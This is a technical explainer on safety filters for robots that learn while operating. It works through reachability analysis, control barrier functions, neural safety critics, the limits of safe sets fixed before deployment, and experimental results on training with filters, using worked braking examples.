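# Safety guarantees computed before deployment and the limits they place on robots that learn while running

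## Safety filters and how a safe set is computed in advance

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error, using a score that the machine learns to raise. Robots usually train in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. In online reinforcement learning, a robot keeps learning from data it gathers while operating, so its errors happen on real hardware and sometimes near people. Engineers therefore often place a safety filter between the learning software and the motors, which lets safe actions through and corrects or replaces unsafe ones. The filter usually checks each action against a safe set, which is roughly the set of situations from which the robot can still avoid an accident. Engineers compute the safe set before deployment from a mathematical model of the robot, and it does not change as the robot learns.

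Early demonstrations of learning on physical machines used cruder protection than safety filters. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) mention an autonomous helicopter with a trained pilot ready to take over, a car that practised power slides on an empty test track, and an aerobatic quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) inside a net. For their own quadrotor, which learned to follow a vertical trajectory close to the ground, they built a filter that let the learning algorithm act freely almost everywhere. The filter imposed a precomputed action only where the drone was about to become unable to avoid the floor.

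*From Learning to Safety* (2025) divides the design of a safety filter into two phases. The offline phase produces a certificate of which states are safe, and the online phase uses it to constrain the robot's actions. In the classic approach, nearly all the computing happens offline.

### What counts as safe

This section uses terms from control theory. The state x is a list of numbers that describes the robot and its surroundings well enough to predict what happens next. For a drone, it includes at least position and velocity. An action u is what the robot sets at each control cycle, such as motor torques, and it must lie in a set U defined by the actuators' limits. The policy is the rule that maps a state to an action, and it is the part that learns.

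Everything the model leaves out goes into a disturbance d. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, put wind, motor wear and plain modelling error under that one heading. Nobody knows d in advance, so the designers assume a range for it, the disturbance bound D. The model itself, which engineers call the dynamics, is then a function f that gives the rate at which the state changes:

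ẋ = f(x, u, d), with u in U and d in D

Finally, the designers specify a failure set, the states that the robot must never enter. For example, a car should not drive off the highway, and a robotic prosthesis should not force a joint past its range of motion.

A robot can be outside the failure set and still be unsafe, because failure may already be unavoidable. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car at 80 km/h that is one metre from the curb. It hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can't prevent the collision. The paper calls such a state irrecoverable and contrasts it with the same car a kilometre away, where many actions would still avoid a collision. If the brakes can slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, it needs about 31 metres to stop from 80 km/h, so every position closer than that is irrecoverable at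 that speed.

According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state where failure is unavoidable. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that checking constraints at each instant is therefore not enough. Engineers need a set of states within which the robot can stay indefinitely.

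That property is called control invariance. A set of states is control invariant if the robot can always remain inside it by choosing suitable actions. It is robustly control invariant if the robot can do so against every disturbance within D. If such a set does not overlap the failure set, a robot that starts inside it can always avoid failure.

Hsu and colleagues point out that finding some set of this kind is easy. In a static environment, the collision-free positions in which the robot stands still form one, but customers may not accept a robot that never moves. Self-driving prototypes used to show a milder form of this excessive caution, taking the off-ramp when they could not find a safe way to merge onto a moderately busy highway. Designers therefore look for the largest such set, usually called simply "the safe set", which contains all the states from which some control can avoid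 the failure set forever, whatever the assumed disturbance does.

Hsu and colleagues say a safety guarantee states the assumed conditions under which a particular class of failure will not happen, much as a maker of self-driving cars specifies the roads and weather for which it designed the car. They therefore reject the complaint that such guarantees promise absolute safety. Probabilistic guarantees tolerate a small chance of failure. Hsu and colleagues find these reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner but troubling on a highway, where the rare event may be the one that matters.

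Given the safe set, an ideal filter can allow every action that keeps the next state inside the set under all disturbances in D and replace only the others. With this filter in place, no policy can bring the robot into the failure set. Engineers can therefore design the filter without knowing the task, and a learning algorithm can rewrite the policy every few minutes without anyone having to re-examine safety. This separation made filters attractive for robots that learn, but the safe set is difficult to obtain.

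### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

The classic method is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, named after the type of differential equation it uses. It computes a safety value function V, which gives each state's worst-case margin to failure, rather than drawing the boundary of the safe set directly.

The computation starts from a simpler function, l(x), that measures how far the robot is from failure right now. The usual choice is the signed distance. Outside the failure set, l is the distance to the nearest failure state, and inside it, l is minus the distance to the nearest state outside. For the car, l is the distance p to the curb.

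One moment of failure is enough, so the quantity of interest is the smallest l along the robot's entire future path. That depends on what the controller does and on what the disturbance does. The method handles both by setting up a game. The controller chooses actions that make the smallest margin as large as possible, and an imaginary opponent chooses disturbances that make it as small as possible:

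V(x) = min over disturbances, max over actions, of the smallest l(x(t)) for t ≥ 0

The opponent may respond to the controller's current action but cannot foresee later ones. If the controller can keep the robot safe against this opponent, it can keep it safe in any real wind within the bound. The approach goes back to Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s. Isaacs showed that the yes-or-no question of whether a pursuer catches an evader can be turned into a game over how close the pursuer gets, and that the best strategies for that game are also best for the original question. Here the original question is whether the robot can avoid failure forever, and it can from exactly those states x where V(x) ≥ 0.

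For the car, the game has a solution on paper. Suppose the disturbance is an unmodelled slope that can push the car forward at up to 2 m/s². The best action is full braking, the worst disturbance is a full push, and the net deceleration is 8 − 2 = 6 m/s². While the car is moving towards the curb at speed v,

V(p, v) = p − v² / (2 × 6)

which is the distance left minus the stopping distance. At 80 km/h the stopping distance is now about 41 metres, ten more than without the slope. One metre from the curb V is about −40, and a kilometre away it is about +959.

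Most robots allow no such formula. For them V comes out of an equation, which Fisac and colleagues write over a finite period that ends at time T:

min { l(x) − V(x, t),  ∂V/∂t + max over u in U, min over d in D, of ∂V/∂x · f(x, u, d) } = 0

V(x, T) = l(x)

This is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality. At time T nothing further can happen, so V equals l. Before that, the smaller of the two expressions in the braces must be zero. The first, l − V, keeps V from exceeding the present margin, because V is the worst margin from now on, including the present one. Where it equals zero, the worst moment is now. The second expression is the rate at which V changes under the best action and the worst disturbance. Where it equals zero, the worst moment lies ahead, and the predicted margin stays constant as long as both sides choose optimally. The car's formula satisfies this condition,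 since under full braking and a full push the stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as the distance to the curb. As T grows towards infinity, V inside the safe set stops depending on t and becomes the V(x) of the game.

A computer usually solves the equation on a grid. In discrete time the procedure runs as follows.

1. Cover the relevant region of states with grid points and store l at each point as the first guess of V.
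2. At each point, go through the possible actions. For each one, find the disturbance in D that leads to the lowest V one time step later. Keep the action for which this lowest value is highest.
3. Replace the stored V with that value or with l at the same point, whichever is smaller.
4. Sweep over the whole grid again, and stop when the values no longer change.

Each sweep looks one time step further ahead. In the car example, the first sweep makes V negative only where the car must hit the curb within one step. The next sweep adds the points from which the car cannot avoid entering that region, and the negative region spreads backwards until it reaches the curve where the distance to the curb equals the stopping distance. According to Hsu and colleagues, the sweeps typically converge after finitely many steps.

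The method handles nonlinear dynamics, actuator limits and adversarial disturbances together, which few alternatives do. Its weakness is that it computes on a grid, so the time and memory needed grow exponentially with the number of state variables. In *DeepReach*, Bansal and Tomlin (2020) ran a standard solver with 101 points along each of three state variables, or about a million points. The same resolution for six variables needs about a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables, and in February 2026 *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) still gave the typical limit as fewer than six. A full rigid-body model of a quadrotor has twelve. Fisac and colleagues used only low-dimensional examples and treated their drone as a simple point mass for the safety analysis.

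### From the stored function to the filter

When the sweeps end, the computer stores V together with a safe action for each state, namely the u in U that maximises the worst-case rate of change of V:

safe action at x = the u in U that maximises [ min over d in D of ∂V/∂x · f(x, u, d) ]

In operation the robot does not solve the game again. It looks up V at its current state and applies the switching rule of Fisac and colleagues:

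applied action = the learned action, if V(x) > 0; the safe action, otherwise

The rule is enough because trajectories are continuous. The state can leave the safe set only by crossing the boundary, where V = 0, and there the safe action keeps V from falling further as long as the disturbance stays within its bound. Inside the boundary, the policy can take any action. The filter could also preserve the guarantee with a gentler correction, by choosing the action closest to the learned one among those that keep V from decreasing. Fisac and colleagues instead impose the safe action because it yields the greatest predicted increase in V, which adds some margin in case the model is inaccurate.

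Digital controllers act at intervals, and a fast robot can cross the boundary of the safe set between one action and the next. Hsu and colleagues, who work in discrete time, use a filter that computes the lowest V the learned action could lead to at the next step and allows the action if that value is at least zero. They add that engineers still have to make sure the robot stays safe between steps.

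The switch can also make the motion rough. If a policy keeps pushing towards the boundary, the filter overrides it, returns control a moment later, and overrides it again. The car in the example would approach the curb at full speed until it was 41 metres away and then brake as hard as it could.

### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions give a smoother intervention by limiting how fast the margin may shrink. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Take a set of states defined by h(x) ≥ 0, where h is a smooth function whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary. The system stays in the set exactly when h does not decrease on the boundary. The barrier condition extends this requirement to the interior, where h may decrease, but only at a rate whose limit drops to zero as h does.

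The definition applies to robots whose dynamics are linear in the action, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, which covers many mechanical systems. The function h is a control barrier function if at every state some action u in U satisfies

∂h/∂x · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where the left side is the rate of change of h, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = kh with a positive constant k. Ames and colleagues show that any sufficiently regular controller that obeys the inequality keeps the robot in the set. There is a useful by-product. If noise or a modelling error does push the state outside, h becomes negative, the right side becomes positive, and the inequality forces h to rise again.

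As a filter, the condition becomes a small optimisation problem at every control step:

minimise ½‖u − u_policy‖² over u in U, subject to ∂h/∂x · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The solution is the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed. When the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear, the problem is a quadratic program, which ordinary robot computers solve in real time. To account for disturbances, Tonkens and colleagues subtract the largest decrease in h that any disturbance d in D could cause.

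Unlike switching, the constraint increases the car's required braking gradually as the margin shrinks. With the V from above as h and k equal to 1 per second, a car travelling at 80 km/h must start braking when the margin has fallen to about 30 metres. The constraint requires half the available braking at about 15 metres and all of it at zero.

All this presupposes a valid h, and finding one is the hard part. The obvious candidate for the car, the plain distance p, fails. Its rate of change is −v, which the brakes cannot alter at that instant, so for a fast car close to the curb no action satisfies the inequality. Tonkens and colleagues class a function like this as an invalid barrier function: it stays clear of the failure set but describes no control invariant set. Where V is smooth enough, it is itself a valid barrier function for the largest safe set, as Hsu and colleagues note, but then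 somebody has to solve the Hamilton–Jacobi equation after all. Otherwise engineers derive h by hand or learn it from examples. Schoellig and colleagues observe that this is cheaper and generally yields only part of the safe set. (They also describe predictive safety filters, which search for an escape plan at every step instead of storing a large set.)

### Neural networks in place of the grid

For robots with many state variables, a neural network can replace the table of grid values. Bansal and Tomlin's DeepReach method trains a network to output V(x, t) using correct values only at the final time. The training program samples random states and times, inserts the network's output and its derivatives into the variational inequality, and measures how far the left side is from zero. Training reduces this error, called the residual. A second error term requires V = l at the final time, because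 otherwise a constant function could satisfy the equation. Training begins at the final time and works backwards.

The residual contains derivatives of V, so the network has to approximate the slopes of V accurately as well as its values. The commonly used ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their slopes are piecewise constant. Bansal and Tomlin used sine activation functions instead, and the alternatives they tried had errors about ten times as large.

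Bansal and Tomlin first tested DeepReach on a pursuit problem with two vehicles and three state variables, for which a nearly exact solution exists. The network's boundary between safe and unsafe states was wrong over 0.43 per cent of the volume. They then tested a nine-variable problem with one pursuer and two evaders. Earlier analyses had treated such vehicles in pairs, but DeepReach found additional unsafe states that no pairwise analysis can find, in which the pursuer can force the two evaders to collide with each other. Training took about 16 hours for the three-variable problem and 25 hours for a driving problem with ten variables, so computation time did not grow exponentially with the number of variables, at least in these examples. But Bansal and Tomlin call the method "primarily suitable for offline computations", and they concede that prediction errors make theoretical guarantees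 hard to give. Even a small error matters at the boundary, because that is where the filter must intervene.

Another approach does without a formula for the dynamics. A safety critic is a network Q(x, u) that estimates the worst future margin if the robot takes action u now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. Reinforcement learning trains it on recorded transitions from a state x to a next state x′, which may come from a simulator or from the robot itself. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, use what has become the standard training target:

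target for Q(x, u) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min { l(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) }

The part in braces is the earlier grid update without the disturbance. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes the updates converge. With γ = 1, the update would leave unchanged a function that gives every state the same very low value, and training could settle on it. When γ is below 1, each update shrinks the difference between any two candidate functions to at most γ times its previous size, so there is only one solution. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, survey this argument and the methods based on it, some of which handle lidar observations with more than a hundred dimensions.

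Discounting can make an unsafe state look safe. Suppose the margin is 10 now and the best attainable value at the next step is −1, so failure is certain. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the state passes as safe. With γ = 0.99, the target is about −0.9, which has the right sign. The discount factor therefore has to be close to 1 before the sign of the critic's output reliably shows whether a state is safe.

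In CrossSafe, a recent example of this approach, Tabbara and colleagues trained a single critic and a matching safe policy offline for several two-armed robots with different limbs. In simulation, a filter trained on four robots lowered the collision rate of a fifth that it had not been trained on. This is a much weaker result than excluding collisions, and Hsu and colleagues state plainly that filters built on neural critics come with no guarantees. Sue and colleagues address the same problem with a tunable threshold. Their filter should in theory override the policy when the critic's value falls to zero, but because the critic is imperfect, they raise the threshold until it errs on the side of caution. Many critics in the survey by Ganai and colleagues also assume no disturbance at all. Hsu and colleagues describe one remedy, training a second network alongside the first to supply the worst-case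 disturbance.

### The inputs that the computation takes as given

The policy appears nowhere in the equation for V, which is why it can go on changing behind the filter. Four other things do appear, and the designers have to settle all of them before the first sweep:

- The dynamics f, which determine where each action leads. A barrier function needs them twice, once in the search for h and again in the constraint at every step. A safety critic absorbs them from its training data.
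- The control limits U, over which the controller maximises. For the car this was the 8 m/s² of braking.
- The disturbance bound D, over which the opponent minimises. For the car this was the 2 m/s² of unmodelled slope.
- The failure set, which enters through l. Fisac and colleagues assume explicitly that it does not change with time.

The finished table stores only the combined effect of these inputs. For the car, it lists a margin in metres for each distance and speed, with no separate entries for the brakes, the slope or the position of the curb.

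## Why a guarantee computed in advance cannot use what the robot learns

Consider a delivery robot that drives towards a wall at speed v. Its brakes can slow it by up to a, and its designers assume that slopes, slippery floors and other unmodelled effects can cancel at most D of that braking. (D here is the size of the largest push in the disturbance bound.) As with the car, the distance the robot needs to stop is

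v² / (2(a − D))

With v = 2 m/s, a = 4 m/s² and D = 1.5 m/s², the stopping distance is 0.80 metres. V is again the distance left minus the stopping distance, and the filter brakes when V falls to zero.

Suppose the floor is better than the designers assumed, and the real disturbance never exceeds 0.3 m/s². The robot could then stop in 0.54 metres. Its sensors provide good evidence of this, because at every emergency stop they record a deceleration of at least 3.7 m/s², where the designers had allowed for 2.5. The learning algorithm can use these recordings to improve the policy, but the filter still brakes at 0.80 metres, however many stops the robot records.

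### The argument, premise by premise

1. The guarantee holds only if its fixed inputs are right.
2. The stored function has no entry for any of those inputs, so a measurement has nothing to correct.
3. The value at one state depends on the values at other states, so engineers cannot safely correct the function one state at a time.

New data can therefore change the guarantee only through a new computation or a separate proof that the old result still holds.

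A guarantee computed in advance holds only under conditions that the computation assumes and never checks. Fisac and colleagues call this dependence on the model a fundamental limitation of any model-based safety analysis. Much of what a robot learns while running, about its brakes, the floor or the wind, is evidence about those conditions.

As for the second premise, the filter uses measurements only to find the robot's current state in the table. A computer also cannot recover the inputs from the table, because different inputs can produce the same value. For example, a = 4 with D = 1.5 gives a stopping distance of 0.80 metres, and so does a = 3 with D = 0.5.

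Control barrier functions are a partial exception, because the disturbance bound also appears in the constraint that the filter applies at every step, and engineers can change it there while the robot runs. But the function h was computed from the old bound. If h is the V computed for D = 1.5 and the real disturbance is 3, then at the boundary even full braking violates the constraint, and the optimisation has no solution.

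The third premise needs an example. Suppose the bound of 1.5 is right everywhere except on a wet strip covering the last 0.30 metres before the wall, where the disturbance can reach 3 and leave only 1 m/s² of braking. To stop within the strip, the robot must enter it at no more than about 0.77 m/s. Slowing from 2 m/s to that speed takes 0.68 metres of dry floor, so the robot must now start braking 0.98 metres from the wall. Travelling at 2 m/s when 0.90 metres from the wall used to be safe but is now irrecoverable, even though the floor at that point is the same as before.

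Suppose an engineer corrects V only inside the strip, where the new measurements come from. The filter still starts braking at 0.80 metres, so the robot enters the strip at 1.22 m/s and hits the wall at about 0.95 m/s. The correction was accurate throughout the strip, but the collision became unavoidable before the robot got there, at states where V had not been corrected. Rerunning the grid sweeps would have carried the change to those states.

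Engineers still build safety filters from sets computed in advance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control* (2026), Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues use a mathematical model to compute, before training, every combination of state and action from which the machine can keep satisfying its constraints. During training and deployment, a filter moves each unsafe action into this set. They considered checking safety during operation instead, but judged it often too slow for machines with fast control loops. The policy explored and converged on real hardware, a test machine with a single degree of freedom. Predictive filters compute during operation, as Schoellig and colleagues note, but they also depend on a model and on a final set of safe states that somebody has to supply.

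### Three different faults

The braking example separates three things that can be wrong with a fixed safe set.

If the real disturbance is 0.3, the filter is too cautious. The robot can still reach the wall, but it must move more slowly than necessary at every distance. At 0.54 metres, the filter allows 1.64 m/s where 2 m/s would be safe. This excess caution causes no accidents, so the only signs of it are slower deliveries and states that the filter keeps the robot from trying as it learns.

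If the real disturbance is 3, perhaps because someone has mopped the floor, the robot needs 2.0 metres to stop and the guarantee is false. From 2.0 metres down to 0.80, the filter allows every action, including acceleration, even though a collision is already unavoidable. At 1.5 metres, for example, the table shows a margin of +0.70 when the true margin is −0.50. The filter brakes at 0.80 metres as before, and the robot hits the wall at about 1.5 m/s. A learning policy makes such a collision more likely, because if the reward favours fast deliveries, training will tend to push the robot to the edge of what the filter permits, where an error in the bound can cause a crash.

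The third fault is in the failure set, not in D. Suppose the robot carries hot soup, and braking at 4 m/s² throws it over whoever is standing nearby. The stopping distance may be correct to the centimetre, but the action the filter treats as safe causes the harm. No amount of data about the floor would expose this mistake, and correcting it raises separate specification problems.

Designers can reduce one of the first two faults by accepting more of the other, but they cannot choose a D that avoids both unless they know the real disturbance. As Fisac and colleagues describe it, a loose bound shrinks the safe set and restricts the learning algorithm, while a tight one may exclude some of what the real robot does, in which case the guarantee may not apply.

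### What survives when the disturbance bound changes

Tightening the disturbance bound does not require a new computation. Fisac and colleagues prove that if a closed set of states M is robustly control invariant under a bound D₁, then it is also robustly control invariant under any bound D₂ that is contained in D₁ at every state on the boundary of M.

As with the switching rule, the proof only has to cover the boundary of M. At every point there, some control policy keeps the robot inside M against every disturbance in D₁. Every disturbance in D₂ is also in D₁, so the same policy works against D₂.

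In the example, M is the set of states where the distance to the wall is at least v²/5, the stopping distance for D = 1.5. When the robot learns that the disturbance is at most 0.3, M is still invariant and the old filter is still safe, but M does not grow. The largest safe set for 0.3 contains all states with a distance of at least v²/7.4, so the filter still forbids the states between the two curves even though they are now provably safe. The result gives no way to find these states without solving the game again with the smaller bound.

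The result does not cover increases in the disturbance, which can break the invariance of M, as happens on the mopped floor. A robot therefore loses performance if it ignores evidence of a smaller disturbance, and may lose its guarantee if it ignores evidence of a larger one.

The condition concerns only the boundary of M. Every set of the form V(x) ≥ α, with α ≥ 0, is itself robustly control invariant under the bound used to compute V. Fisac and colleagues conclude that the filter can keep the robot inside such a set whenever the real disturbance respects the bound at the states where V = α, even if it violates the bound elsewhere. For the wet strip, engineers could make the filter act when V falls to 0.30 instead of zero. At 2 m/s the robot would then start braking 1.10 metres from the wall and stop before reaching the strip. This would restore the guarantee without a new computation, but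 the robot could no longer use the strip at all, whereas a recomputed filter would let it drive up to the wall.

A stored table can accommodate no more than this. If the disturbance were 3 across the whole floor, it would exceed the bound at every level of V, and the result would provide no safe threshold. Fisac and colleagues add that the theorem does not specify which α the controller should choose or whether a suitable one exists. In their quadrotor experiments, they tried to determine this from flight data.

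Replacing an old safe set with a new one can cause problems even when the new set is correct, because the robot may be inside the old set but outside the new one. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, makes this point for controllers that plan a few seconds ahead and must end each plan in a safe set. If that set changes over time, each version must be invariant and successive versions must also be compatible, or the controller may have no valid plan.

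### The case for leaving the filter alone

A defender of fixed filters can accept all of this and argue that it doesn't matter, because the policy is what needs to learn and a good filter does not stop it from learning anything useful. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved a formal version of this argument in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*.

Oh and colleagues work with a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning. At each step, the robot takes an action a in a state s, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on s and a. The robot aims to maximise J, the expected sum of rewards, in which later rewards count for less. Oh and colleagues add a failure set and require that the probability of ever entering it be exactly zero. This is stricter than much work on safe reinforcement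 learning, which limits the expected number of violations or the expected penalty for them, and so allows an occasional catastrophe.

Let Ω* be the safe set. An action is safe at s if every next state it can lead to lies in Ω*. A perfect filter φ then meets two conditions at every state in Ω*:

- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever action a the policy proposes.
- φ(s, a) = a if a is already safe.

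The theorem makes three claims about learning with such a filter in place. The robot never leaves Ω* during training, whatever algorithm produces the policies. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter. And if the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best possible reward in the filtered environment, then that policy, run through the same filter, satisfies

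J(s) ≥ J*(s) − ε for every s in Ω*

where J* is the best reward that any safe policy could achieve.

The best performance possible with a perfect filter equals that of the best safe policy. The filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the learner can still find all of them. It turns anything else the learner proposes into a safe action, so the learner cannot do better than the best safe policy.

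Oh and colleagues conclude that engineers need to compute the filter only once for any number of tasks, provided that the transition probabilities and the failure set stay the same. If the delivery robot starts sweeping floors, it should keep the same filter because its stopping distance does not change.

The idea was tested on a simulated wheeled robot in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of benchmark tasks. In one task the robot drove to a goal past four pillars. In the other it followed a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. The robot used one of two filters. One looked up a learned safety value. The other simulated the proposed action followed by an emergency stop, and allowed the action only if the simulated robot reached a state known to be safe. Over five training runs per task, the simulation-based filter allowed no violations. The value-based filter allowed some, though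 fewer than either of two unfiltered comparison methods. With both filters the final reward matched or exceeded that of the comparison methods. On the circle task the simulation-based filter also made learning considerably faster, probably because the robot spent no time driving into the wall.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to contests between two robots. If both robots have perfect filters and neither can do better in the filtered game by changing its own policy, then the same policies have a similar property in the original game: neither robot can do better by switching to another safe policy.

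### What the theorem's conditions demand

The theorem is correct, and it shows that a safety filter need not reduce performance in the long run, contrary to common belief. Its conditions determine whether it also refutes the argument against fixed filters.

The most demanding assumption is that engineers have a perfect filter, which requires the exact largest safe set. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) describes exact computation of control invariant sets as generally intractable for nonlinear systems and notes that numerical approximations compromise the guarantees. The benchmark that Oh and colleagues used provides more than 40 variables, far too many for a grid, so they used neural approximations, and one of their filters let violations through as a result. The other succeeded because a stationary car is known to be safe. A walking robot in mid-stride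 cannot reach a known safe state as easily.

The filter must also be perfect for the real robot. The theorem defines safe actions by the next states that can actually occur, so a filter whose disturbance bound is too high or too low is not perfect. With D = 1.5 on a floor where the disturbance is 0.3, the filter overrides safe actions, which violates the second condition. On the mopped floor it lets unsafe actions through, which violates the first. The theorem assumes the designers already have the right bound, while the argument against fixed filters is about how they could find it, so the two do not really conflict.

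Engineers often estimate the bound from a limited set of measurements. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) did this in *Safety Filtering While Training* for flights with a small quadrotor, comparing the measured states with those their model predicted. The largest error was 0.1267. Because there were many outliers, they set the bound at the mean plus three standard deviations, which was 0.0515, less than half the largest error they had observed. This is understandable, since a bound that covers every outlier may leave the robot little room to move, but a filter built on the smaller bound does not satisfy the conditions of the theorem.

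Next, the transition probabilities must not change over time, but they do change as tyres wear, batteries weaken, and a delivery robot carries different loads. Designers can keep the guarantee by using one bound wide enough to cover all these changes, but this brings back the excess caution that the example started with. The failure set must stay the same too, so the theorem stops applying once someone identifies a new kind of harm. Every training episode must also begin in Ω*, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but harder with a robot that someone has just switched on at the top of a ramp.

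Finally, the result is asymptotic, meaning that it applies only to the policy the algorithm approaches with unlimited training. Oh and colleagues leave the rate of learning for future work, and in their experiments the filter sped up learning much more on one task than on the other. A robot that learns on the job may do most of its work before its policy converges.

### What overrides do to the data

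A safety filter changes the data the policy learns from. When the filter overrides an action, the robot carries out the corrected action and records the outcome, so it never observes what the policy's proposed action would have done.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that, during training, algorithms that learn only from the current policy's behaviour must store the proposed action with the outcome of the corrected one, as if the filter were part of the physical world. Algorithms that can learn from other policies' data may instead store the corrected action and treat the filter as an expert to imitate.

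The first option is consistent, but it can leave the learner with little to go on. Take the delivery robot at the boundary of its safe set, with a filter that imposes full braking. The policy may propose to accelerate hard, to accelerate gently or to coast. All three lead to the same braking, the same next state and the same reward, so the data contain no sign that coasting was closer to being acceptable. A penalty for the size of the correction supplies the missing signal. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract this amount from the reward at each step:

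α ‖u_policy − u_filter‖²

where u_policy is the proposed action, u_filter is the corrected one, and α sets the weight of the penalty. A proposal further from the safe action now costs more.

Without such a signal, or without any experience of the filter, a policy may keep triggering overrides that make the robot's motion rough, an effect known as chattering.

### Training with the filter in place

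Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured these effects on a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables. It had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, but the position limits were 5 per cent smaller than the figure, so following the path exactly would break them. Their filter plans ahead at each step instead of using a stored set, but its model and disturbance bound are just as fixed. One group of policies was trained without the filter, which was added only afterwards. The other was trained with the filter correcting every action, the penalty above, and every episode starting from a state the filter could certify. The highest possible return (the total reward for one flight) was 250.

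| | Filter added afterwards | Filter in training, α = 0.1 | Filter in training, α = 1 | Filter in training, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return with the filter | 200.2 | 212.6 | 214.1 | 210.7 |
| Return without the filter | 222.1 | 11.2 | 31.2 | 210.7 |
| Rate of change of motor commands | 16.4 | 9.4 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Training steps that broke a limit | 82.8% | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% |
| Computing time per training step | 2.3 ms | 14.6 ms | 11.6 ms | 13.5 ms |

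Adding the filter after training reduced the first group's return by about a tenth. Training with the filter recovered more than half of that loss, made the motor commands much smoother, and nearly eliminated violations during training. The few that remained came from softening the limits so that the filter's optimisation always had a solution.

The gain in return from training with the filter is smaller against a better baseline. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also trained policies without the filter but penalised violations, and the best of these reached 210.3 when they added the filter afterwards. Training with the filter scored four points higher, which means little when the standard deviations are around 14. The results were similar on a real quadrotor, where they flew each policy five times after training it in simulation. Training with the filter raised the return from 263.5 to 316.1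 out of 375, but training with a penalty for violations reached 311.7. A stronger reason to filter during training is that the robot rarely breaks a limit while it learns, which matters most when it trains on real hardware.

The second row of the table shows that policies trained with a weak penalty came to rely on the filter. Without it, their return fell from over 200 to 31 or 11. A policy that has adapted to one filter has in effect learned the behaviour of the robot and the filter together. Updating the filter with a better safe set is a much milder change than removing it, but it still changes the environment that the policy learned in, so some retraining may be necessary.

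Wu and colleagues studied the same question in a harder setting, a game in which two four-legged robots each try to cross the other's line. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They trained a neural safety filter against a simulated adversary, then trained the playing policy with the filter in place. They compared this policy with four methods that learn safety and play together. In simulation, their policy won 76.5 per cent of its games and avoided violations in 90.0 per cent, compared with 56.0 and 84.2 per cent for the best unfiltered method.

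Wu and colleagues then gave the other four methods the same filter, but only after training. In this game, the share of games without violations rose by up to 22.4 percentage points, while win rates changed by at most 7.4 points and stayed far behind. In a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter after training cut the best of the four methods from 68.1 to 46.0 per cent of games won and made it no safer. The researchers explain that policies trained without the filter kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter intervened often and disrupted their play.

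Against a human opponent on a real field, the policy trained with the filter scored in seven of ten attacks and succeeded in seven of ten defences. The next-best method succeeded in five attacks and six defences, a small difference for so few trials. The filter-trained policy still broke a safety rule in two attacks and one defence, so the learned filter was far from perfect. Wu and colleagues name guarantees for imperfect filters as an open research question.

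### Filters on robot foundation models

Many newer robots start from a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model learns mainly by imitating human demonstrations and tends to be reliable only in situations similar to those in its training data. A filter can push the robot out of those familiar situations.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured how much this matters. They tested two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on a robot arm with two tasks, putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer. An obstacle always blocked the direct path. The filter was a control barrier function that located the obstacle with a depth camera and kept an ellipsoid around the gripper apart from an ellipsoid around the obstacle. The table gives the share of 20 attempts in which the robot completed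 the task.

| | No filter | Filter | Filter, varied demonstrations | Filter, avoidance demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The robot hit the obstacle in every attempt without the filter, including the ones where it finished the task, and never hit it with the filter. But with the filter, π0.5 completed each task only once in 20 attempts. The correction moved the arm around the obstacle to positions that did not occur in the demonstrations, and the model could not resume the task from there. GR00T N1.5 was less affected, completing slightly more attempts at one task with the filter and clearly fewer at the other.

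The last two columns show the effect of better data. Huang and colleagues kept the number of demonstrations the same but varied the paths. The operator either took curved and sideways routes with no obstacle present or steered around an obstacle in several ways. Both methods restored most of the lost success, and usually raised it above that of the unfiltered robot. The filter was still necessary. Without it, π0.5 trained on varied demonstrations avoided collisions in only 80 per cent of attempts at the sponge task, and in 50 per cent when the obstacles differed from those in training.

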